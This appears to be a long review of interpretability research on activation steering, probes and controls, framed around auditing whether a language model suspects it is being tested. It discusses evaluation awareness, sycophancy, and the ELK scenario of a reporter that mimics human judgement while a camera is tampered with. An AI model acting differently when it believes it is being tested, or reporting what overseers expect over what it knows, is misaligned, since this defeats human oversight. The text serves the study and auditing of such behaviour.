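For the office scenario, the closest equivalent of swapping the move is to ask follow-up questions that require opposite answers, such as "Could a researcher be reading this?" and "Will the customer lose money?"

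### Function vectors and natural-sized changes

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works the same way. They used function vectors, which are steering vectors made from the outputs of a few attention heads that matter for a task. For English-to-Spanish translation, they wrote prompts with ten correct examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", and matching prompts with the Spanish words shuffled so that the pairs were no longer translations. They found the heads whose outputs most helped the model translate when inserted into a shuffled prompt, and averaged these heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts.

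In the state-tracking puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new quaternion items, compared with 80% for the state edit. But the function vector was more than twice as large as the edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit. So we can't infer from similar outputs that a vector has written to the state we had in mind. The two methods might still have worked in the same way, because later layers could have converted the function vector into a change of the bit.

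Translation has no hidden bit with a known update rule, so the researchers needed another comparison for word tasks. If steering produces the model's natural translation state, then transplanting that state should work, and so should a steering vector about the same size as the natural change. They tested this on 64 new prompts for each of two models, starting from the shuffled prompt each time and measuring how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with those from the correct prompt. This made both models choose the right answer every time.

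| Change made to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its working strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's function vector, same length as the working one | 66.5% | −2.8% |

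The function vectors worked only when they were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect. The last row also shows that in Qwen the vector's direction was not specific to the task, a problem the next section discusses.

Two further tests gave evidence against the idea that the vector had put the model into a lasting new state. In one, the researchers added the vector and subtracted it some layers later. If the layers in between had converted it into a representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network (layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama). By that depth, comparison vectors also affected the answers.

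The other test resembles the relettering of multiple-choice options by Gao and colleagues. The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers swapped the assignment while keeping the task the same. Let $g_0$ be the change that steering makes to the margin for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ the change when label 1 is correct. A vector that meant "give the correct answer" would make $g_0$ positive and $g_1$ negative, so half their difference,

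$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2},$$

would be positive. It was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. Half their sum, which measures a push toward one label regardless of its meaning, was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. From these figures we can recover $g_0 = -1.41$ and $g_1 = -0.78$ for Qwen, which means that steering favoured label 1 under both assignments. The unsteered Qwen model followed the assigned labels 93% of the time, so it understood the instruction well enough.

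The experiment shows that a vector can change the answer without recreating the activation from which the model would normally produce it, but I would not conclude that steering vectors in general only force outputs. Shih and colleagues studied one task at one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The task, layer and steering strength differed between Qwen and Llama, so the contrast in their results may not come from the models themselves. The transplant changed only the last token, so later layers could attend again to the shuffled examples earlier in the prompt. The natural state may also be spread over several tokens or layers, which would explain why restoring it at every remaining layer succeeded and restoring it once did not.

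### Steering as a shift in the model's odds

The effects of steering can still be very regular. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that steering a model and giving it examples in the prompt both change its belief in a concept. Most of their concepts were personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They showed Llama-3.1-8B a statement, asked whether it was something the model would say, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They placed up to 128 examples of answers in that persona before the question and added a steering vector for the persona at various strengths.

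Their model treats the persona $c$ as a hypothesis. Its odds, $o(c \mid x)$, are the probability of $c$ given the prompt $x$ divided by the probability that $c$ is false. In logarithms, Bayes' theorem says that the final odds are the prior odds plus the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues add a term for steering:

$$\log o(c \mid x) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The steering strength is $m$ and the number of examples is $N$. The constant $b$ is the log odds before any steering or examples, $a$ sets how much steering counts, $\gamma$ sets how much examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each extra example count for less than the one before.

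The steering term follows from assuming that the model represents the persona linearly, so that the log odds are a linear function of the activation, $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. Adding $m v$ to the activation then adds $m(w \cdot v)$ to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because the prior, unlike the evidence, does not depend on the prompt.

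For example, take the invented values $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the odds become even when $0.5\sqrt{N} = 4$, which takes 64 examples. With steering at $m = 1$, $0.5\sqrt{N}$ only has to reach 2, so 16 examples are enough. A little steering can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour if the prompt has already brought the model close to even odds.

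Across five personas, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The equation also predicted how many examples would make the odds even, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model's belief in the persona equals its probability of giving the answer that fits the persona. They do not separately measure what the model takes to be true about itself or anything else. Role-play would produce the same rising curve as a real change of opinion.

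The fit does count against the simplest kind of forcing, in which the vectors push the model toward the same word for every statement. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so such a push would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. Instead, the vectors shifted the answers toward the persona's on both halves. This is good evidence that the model was working out what the persona would say, which supports the capacity reading.

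But the fit can't show that steering changes a prior, because any intervention that adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the persona's answer gives the same curve, wherever in the model it acts. It also can't show that steering and examples produce the same internal state. Shih and colleagues made their function vectors from prompts with examples, and those vectors improved the answers without reproducing the activations that the examples produced. The equation could accurately describe the behaviour in both experiments even if the underlying computations differed.

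The regular pattern also holds only over a limited range of strengths, from about −3 to 3 for the darker personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for moral nihilism. At much larger strengths, the share of answers that fitted the persona fell to 50%, even after many examples, which is the same score a model would get by giving the same word to every question.

### Straight lines and curved representations

Such a breakdown could occur because adding a vector moves activations in a straight line, while the model's own activations may lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) examined a case where they knew what the model should expect. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely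 matched the distribution that had produced the list. We can think of its prediction as a belief about the distribution's mean and spread.

The researchers collected activations for lists of numbers with means from 300 to 700 and the same spread, and found that the activations formed a smooth curve. They then subtracted the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for 700, and added half of this difference to activations from lists with a mean of 300. If the representation were straight, the model should have predicted numbers around 500 with the usual spread. Once steering had brought the mean to 500, however, the predictions were far more spread out than in any of the original lists. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean shifted and the spread stayed close to 100.

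On a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, the midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. If distance from the centre encoded the model's certainty, a researcher who moved the internal state to that midpoint, meaning to change only its angle, would change the model's certainty too. Similarly, a vector meant to make a model suspect a test might also make it less sure of everything else about the scenario, and this uncertainty could cause some of the change in its behaviour.

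Sarfati and colleagues also found that their model does not behave like an ideal Bayesian reasoner that expects the distribution to stay fixed. They gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. After 300 of the new numbers, a reasoner averaging over the whole list would expect a mean of about 392. Llama's prediction had moved to about 700 well before then. The spread of its predictions widened after the switch and took about 300 numbers to settle. A reasoner that allowed for sudden changes would also adapt faster, so the model's behavior may reflect different assumptions. These results concern number lists and mostly one small model. It is harder to say what the corresponding curve would be for a concept such as being tested.

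### States that researchers can read but not rewrite

In other experiments, steering along a readable direction has almost no effect. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a sequence. In six open-weight models, a linear readout at the last prompt token recovered the count, giving the exact number 69% to 96% of the time in early layers. But setting this quantity to a different number left the answer unchanged at almost every layer in every model.

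In three of the models, however, shifting the same kind of quantity across the positions of the items, at middle layers, did change the answer. Dai and Fan also replaced the activations of the last few items with those from another sequence, and the model continued from that sequence's count. The models therefore used a running count that the researchers could alter, but the copy that was easy to read at the last token did not determine the answer. If Dai and Fan had intervened only at the last token, they might have concluded that the models ignored the count.

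Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, obtained a similar result in a more realistic task. They had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid, collect a key and open a door. From the activations of the last 12 or so tokens of its reasoning, they could predict how settled it was on its next move with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Yet when they added a steering vector for a particular move, the model chose that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random vector of equal length. Transplanting a small subspace from another run never produced the intended move, and transplanting the entire 12-token state produced it in 20.8% of cases.

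Changing the text worked far better than steering. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. The comparison with a steering vector is uneven, because a sentence affects every layer and gives the model a reason it can work with. In the steering experiment, the readout also measured how settled the decision was, whereas the edits were meant to change which move the model settled on. The counting experiment is stronger evidence for a state that can be read but not rewritten, because the researchers edited the same quantity that they had read.

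In three decisions in the grid experiment, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that a wall was there. It may have had this information and failed to use it, or the separate question may have prompted it to work out something it had not considered when it moved. In either case, its correct answer did not show what it had acted on.

An edit can also fail because of the method used to make it. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* includes a second environment, Rayworld, in which a model receives rows of 128 light readings from a scene with two moving discs and predicts the next row. Probes could read the discs' positions from the model's activations, but steering along the probes' directions did not move the discs in its predictions. The researchers then trained a network to produce an activation from a set of positions. When they overwrote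 the model's activation at one layer with this output, the model's next prediction showed the discs in the new positions.

Brodjian and colleagues concluded that the model probably never forms a single abstract representation of where the discs are, although the result looks at first like a successful edit of its beliefs about them. The model appears to shift its recent views and gradually refine them into the next one. The reverse network succeeded by approximating that half-finished view, so the intervention had supplied a draft of the output. The success or failure of steering therefore doesn't show whether a model computes from a state. Shih and colleagues could go further only because they knew how each possible next move should change the edited state.

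For most of the states that auditors care about, no rule specifies the correct internal state. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to keep part of the test without such a rule. They store a model's activation after it has read some facts about relations, a program or a proof, and only then choose what to ask it to do, such as compare two items, invert a relation or update a value. They treat two activations as equivalent if they lead to similar answers across all of these operations, even if nobody knows in advance what the activations represent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a single compact code shared by all the operations described the responses more concisely than a separate code for each. Blocking the pathways that carried this code removed about 75% of the effect of transplanting it, compared with 15% for similar pathways elsewhere.

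Ma and colleagues also tried their method on 16 small transformers whose internal organisation they had designed. It identified 14 correctly, but it classified one of the 12 that had no single shared code as having one. They limit their conclusions to the operations they tested. To apply the idea to evaluation awareness, researchers would need a varied set of follow-up questions and decisions for which it matters whether the scenario is a test. They could then check whether a steered activation leads to the same responses as the activation from a prompt that plainly states that the scenario is a test.

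## Controls that test whether the named concept caused the change

When no rule determines the correct internal state, an auditor has only a vector, a label such as "being tested", and a change in the output. The labelled concept may have caused the change, but there are at least four other explanations. The vector may have disrupted the model generally, so that almost any vector of similar strength would have had the same effect. It may also represent a second concept that tends to accompany the first, such as suspicion of the user. The change may result from how the researchers built the vector, for example from a template that all their example prompts shared. Or the vector may have activated a pathway in the model that ordinary prompts do not activate.

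If any of these alternative explanations is right, we learn little from the output about whether the model has the named concept, let alone whether it believes anything about it. Controls can rule out the alternatives one at a time, but they can't show that the model held a belief, because they compare interventions with each other, and any belief would belong to the unsteered run.

### Matching interventions by their effect on unrelated text

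In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They built the vector in the usual way, by averaging the differences between paired examples, and added it at layer 28 to every token after the prompt. It raised the margin for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 on 128 test items. They then ran the same test on 960 other vectors.

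Such comparisons usually give every vector the same length. But a model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, so two vectors of equal length can disturb it by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead matched the vectors by how much they changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts that had nothing to do with sycophancy:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_v(y \mid x)}\right]$$

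Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the unsteered model's probability for token $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_v$ is the same probability with the vector added. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. A shift from 50:50 to about 71:29 between two tokens has a divergence of 0.10. The researchers adjusted the strength of each vector until $\kappa$ lay between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the neutral prompts for this, so they could not tune a vector's strength to get the result they wanted.

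The 960 vectors came from three families of 320. The first consisted of random directions. The second consisted of random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. For the third, the researchers reused the original paired examples but tossed a coin for each pair to decide which member counted as sycophantic:

$$v_{\text{flipped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

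where $d_i$ is the activation difference for pair $i$. These sign-randomised vectors keep the wording, the template and the averaging procedure, and scramble only the labels. If they work as well as the original, the labels may not have mattered.

| Comparison family | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors with a larger effect than the original | Adjusted p-value | Cosine with the original of 0.5 or more |
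|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance. The original vector passed against the first two families but failed against the third, where four of the 320 sign-randomised vectors had a larger effect, giving a p-value of (1 + 4)/(320 + 1), or 0.016. The failure was narrow, since the original vector would have passed if only two had had a larger effect.

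The plan also required the vector to do well on the items where it worked worst, so that a good average could not hide many items that moved the wrong way. The vector failed that requirement against all three families. Luo and colleagues don't know how large an effect this part of the test can detect, and they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it. The vector's sign clearly mattered, since adding its negative moved the margin by −3.90.

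A test that no vector could pass would be uninformative, so the researchers also tried vectors meant to make a model continue an English text in French. These passed every part of a similar test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to make language less toxic passed only in DeepSeek. But none of these vectors still passed when the researchers slightly relaxed the test's statistical assumptions.

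### Why random directions are a weak control

Most papers use only the first family of controls. *Angular Steering* (2025), for example, reports that control over refusals got worse in most models when a random direction replaced one of the two directions that defined the steering plane. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described later, also used random features for comparison.

The trouble is that nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given one. Researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. On a flat map, a third of all directions lie within 60° of north and so have a cosine of at least 0.5 with it. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activations in Qwen3-14B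 have 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014, which matches what Luo and colleagues measured.

A random direction is almost never similar to the vector under test or to a vector for a rival concept. If we want to know whether a vector makes a model honest or merely blunt, a useful comparison would be a vector for bluntness, but we could draw random directions for a very long time without getting anything like one.

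The measured effects illustrate that outperforming random directions establishes little. Random directions produced 26.5% of the original vector's effect on average. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original, which are more than 70° away from it, produced 73%, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%. These averages pool three families for one behaviour at one layer, but they suggest that many quite different vectors would have supported the same main result.

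Random directions can therefore rule out general disruption, the crudest version of the forcing reading, but not more specific kinds of forcing. The NormBank vectors described earlier raised the margin for the letters well beyond what random vectors did, yet their effect still followed the answer's letter instead of its meaning. Random mixtures of the model's main directions of variation are a somewhat harder test, since they show whether any push along those directions would have the same effect.

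Sign-randomised vectors have the opposite problem, because many of them resemble the original. A quarter had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original, and the four that had a larger effect had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. If every pair of examples differed in exactly the same direction $u$, the average would be a multiple of $u$ whatever the coin tosses. Unless the tosses cancelled exactly, rescaling would then produce either the original vector or its opposite. Real pairs agree less, but using more of them doesn't reliably reduce the resemblance, because the shared part and the rest shrink at the same rate.

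Luo and colleagues, who calculated these cosines after seeing the results, point out that the p-value is still valid despite the overlap, as long as either member of a pair could equally well have carried either label if the labels made no difference. But the overlap makes a failure harder to interpret, because the labels may have been irrelevant or the comparison vectors may have been too close to the original for the test to detect a difference. A pass would be more informative, because it would rule out a construction artefact that survives scrambled labels, and with it another version of the forcing reading.

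### A second concept in the same vector

None of the three families tests directly for a bundled concept. A vector against sycophancy might make a model more truthful, or just make it contradict the user. These effects look identical if the user is always wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and a matching one in which the user was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways.

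In all four combinations, the vectors raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper would normally report. In three of the four, they also lowered that score when the user was right, which fits a tendency to contradict the user better than it fits truthfulness. Three people then rated the models' free-form answers, and the results were different. The vector made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no sign of harm when the user was right, while Qwen3-14B hardly improved. The concept the vector seemed to carry therefore depended on how the researchers measured its effect.

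Mirrored prompts can exclude a bundled concept if the two concepts predict different behaviour. In our office scenario, a model that takes the task to be a test should show less concern about the customer's money, whereas a model that has merely become suspicious should show more. If the steered model shows less concern, this supports the capacity reading, because the model has used the right concept to work out something the vector did not specify. This result still doesn't show that the concept was active before steering.

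Broader measurements of side effects suggest that steering vectors often change more than the concepts they are named after. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering refusals also shifted many other behaviours. Reducing one type of bias could worsen another, and steering against hallucination moved political views in opposite directions in different models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case, so a researcher who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have missed these side effects.

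We can't predict these side effects from the geometry of the vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier findings that making two vectors perpendicular doesn't stop one from affecting the other's behaviour, and that similarity between vectors is a poor predictor of what steering will do. Researchers have to measure the other behaviours and decide which changes count against the label. For a "test" vector, a shift in how the model assesses the customer's losses would support the label, but a shift in its views on tax policy would not. Asking unrelated questions, as researchers also do when they test self-reports, helps to distinguish these two kinds of change.

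Steering that works on average can also fail on individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. On about a third of the test items, steering shifted the model's output in the opposite direction from the one intended, with rates ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. An auditor who has validated a vector on a thousand prompts therefore can't assume it had the intended effect in the specific scenario being audited.

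Vectors were more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. But this similarity also makes sign-randomised vectors resemble the original, so this control is least informative for the vectors that are likely to steer best.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Braun and colleagues built their vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, yet the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If nearly perpendicular vectors have the same effect, we can't tell from the effect which of them is the model's own representation of the concept.

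Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a proof that this is a general problem. For small interventions, the steered logits are approximately

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

where $o_0$ are the unsteered logits and the matrix $J$ describes how each logit responds to each number in the activation. Suppose some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then $J(v + v_0) = J v$, and adding any amount of $v_0$ to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged. For instance, if a model had a two-number activation and its output depended only on their sum, the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) would have identical effects, although they are perpendicular.

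The proof holds only where the linear approximation does. It also requires a direction with exactly zero effect, which may not exist because language models have many more logits than activation dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier work suggesting that $J$ in large models responds to fewer directions than the activation has dimensions. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect in one conversation may have one in another. Testing on varied prompts can therefore narrow down the candidates.

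Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding a random perpendicular vector to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, made a negligible difference on average. But the added vector had length one, while the steering vectors kept their original length, so the change may have been relatively small. They also compared vectors built by two different methods. In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had almost the same effect. We would expect this if many vectors were equivalent, but also if neither vector had much effect.

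Behaviour on a limited set of prompts doesn't determine a unique direction, so successful steering can't by itself exclude any of the three readings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that a network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and that different analyses may find different ones. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If the procedure finds a "concept" in that copy, which has learned nothing, then the procedure produced it, and the result supports neither the capacity reading nor the belief reading.

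### Pathways that are normally idle

Even a direction that passes these tests may work through a part of the model that doesn't affect the output on ordinary prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), shows how this can happen in a tiny network. The network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first hidden value is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

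Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in only the part of the activation from a run on 5 that lies along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output would also be 5 if we had overwritten the network's record of its input with 5, but that record, the third value, is still 1. The first value, which is disconnected from the output, differed between the two runs, and the patch used that difference to change the normally idle second value, which does affect the output.

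Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, the model names Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in one feed-forward network to make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the margin in favour of the right name. After they took out the part of the direction that was disconnected from the output, patching removed only 13.5%. Replacing the network's entire activation increased the margin by 8%.

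Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the training method, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to the third hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees determines the output. With its disconnected part removed, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject the correct answer too. They also noted that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's choice of name in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so one that shifts half the margin still matters.

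Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test, but the comparison with the whole activation doesn't depend on that test. The whole activation from the other run contains everything this part of GPT-2 computes there, and copying it in did not move the answer toward the other name. The learned direction therefore produced an effect that this part of the model does not normally have.

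*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general control. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the activation would then have to contribute about −55% to bring the total from 46.7% down to −8%. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has the opposite effect, and training that rewards large effects tends to find such parts. On one benchmark, learned directions typically scored two to three times as high as the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when the directions were trained to match the effect of the whole activation instead.

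A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction represents the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied patching, and simple average-difference vectors are less prone to this problem because they aren't trained to maximise an effect. However, researchers often choose the layer and strength that work best, which is a milder form of the same selection. If a "test" vector produces the statement at a layer where the whole activation from a genuine test prompt does not, that supports the forcing reading. As with the natural-scale comparison in the previous section, the model may still carry the information across several layers or tokens.

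Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that all three common methods they examined pushed activations outside the range the model normally produces. Many such shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. The paper also constructs a harmful case, in which activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive, which never happens for these four activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's total to 0.5, so the unit becomes active and by itself flips the decision to A. Adding the same vector to the second B activation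 also changes the output to "A", but through a unit that class A does use.

Measuring how unusual the altered activation is can fail to detect the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted idle pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on those pathways. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

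In a better test, Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding later neurons within the ranges seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the decision no longer holds under this constraint, it depended on unusual activity. The test worked well at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

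In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons, compared with at most 0.2% for average-difference vectors. This is good evidence that the simplest kind of idle pathway is rare on these grammatical tasks. The same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range, so it can rule out forcing through out-of-range neurons but not through an unusual combination of in-range ones.

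## Steering toward truth and away from deception

Some steering vectors are meant to make a model more truthful in general. If auditors had one that worked, they could add it, ask the model whether it thought it was being tested, and have much better reason to accept the answer. But researchers need known answers to build and check such a vector, and they want to use it on questions they can't answer themselves.

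### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering is why a diamond will still appear on the screen. This is latent knowledge, information that a system holds and could use but does not state when asked.

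Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers only in cases simple enough for them to understand. A reporter could do well on those cases in two ways. A "direct translator" would convert the predictor's state into human terms. A "human simulator" would work out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan. As long as people judge every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and get the same training score. Their answers differ when the camera fools people, which is when we need the reporter. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

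An intervention seems able to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose we change the predictor's internal record of the tampering but leave the predicted footage and the plan unchanged. The direct translator's answer should change, but the human simulator's should stay the same because a person who saw the same footage would reach the same conclusion.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that treats this state as a random seed. If a person who saw the footage would give the diamond a 90% chance of being safe, the reporter uses the seed to answer "safe" nine times in ten. Its answers change with the state, but in ways unrelated to tampering.

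The answer therefore has to change in the right way, and to check this we need to know which internal change corresponds to tampering. We knew the corresponding change in the hidden-bit puzzle described earlier because the rules specified it. In the vault, we would have to find the representation of tampering ourselves, but then we could read it directly and would hardly need a reporter.

If people labelled the statements used to build a language model's truth vector, the vector may represent what is true or what people believe is true, and we can't tell which from those statements alone.

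### Looking for truth without labels

One response is to do without human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activation for each version. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the last word. Then they trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

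$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 would incur no penalty from the first term. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias toward particular words. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a series of incorrect answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's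 activations therefore still contained the correct answers when its outputs had got worse, as we would expect of latent knowledge.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that minimizing the loss does not guarantee that a probe finds knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property holds and the reverse when it does not. Which property a probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

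Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS probes on film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt and trained the probes on activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Such a probe is a small human simulator, and the researchers expect later methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from what a character would say.

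Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes failed on negated sentences. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do have beliefs. Consistency under negation is a very weak requirement, because a record of what most people think, or of what an encyclopaedia would print, satisfies it nearly as well as a record of the truth.

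### Better answers and three explanations for them

CCS only reads activations, but Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea to change a model's answers, in a method called inference-time intervention. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) explains the method. Li's group trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether an answer was truthful, and the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the activations of the most informative heads along a "truthful" direction while the model wrote its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people and models are prone to answer with common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Improvements on ordinary knowledge tests were smaller.

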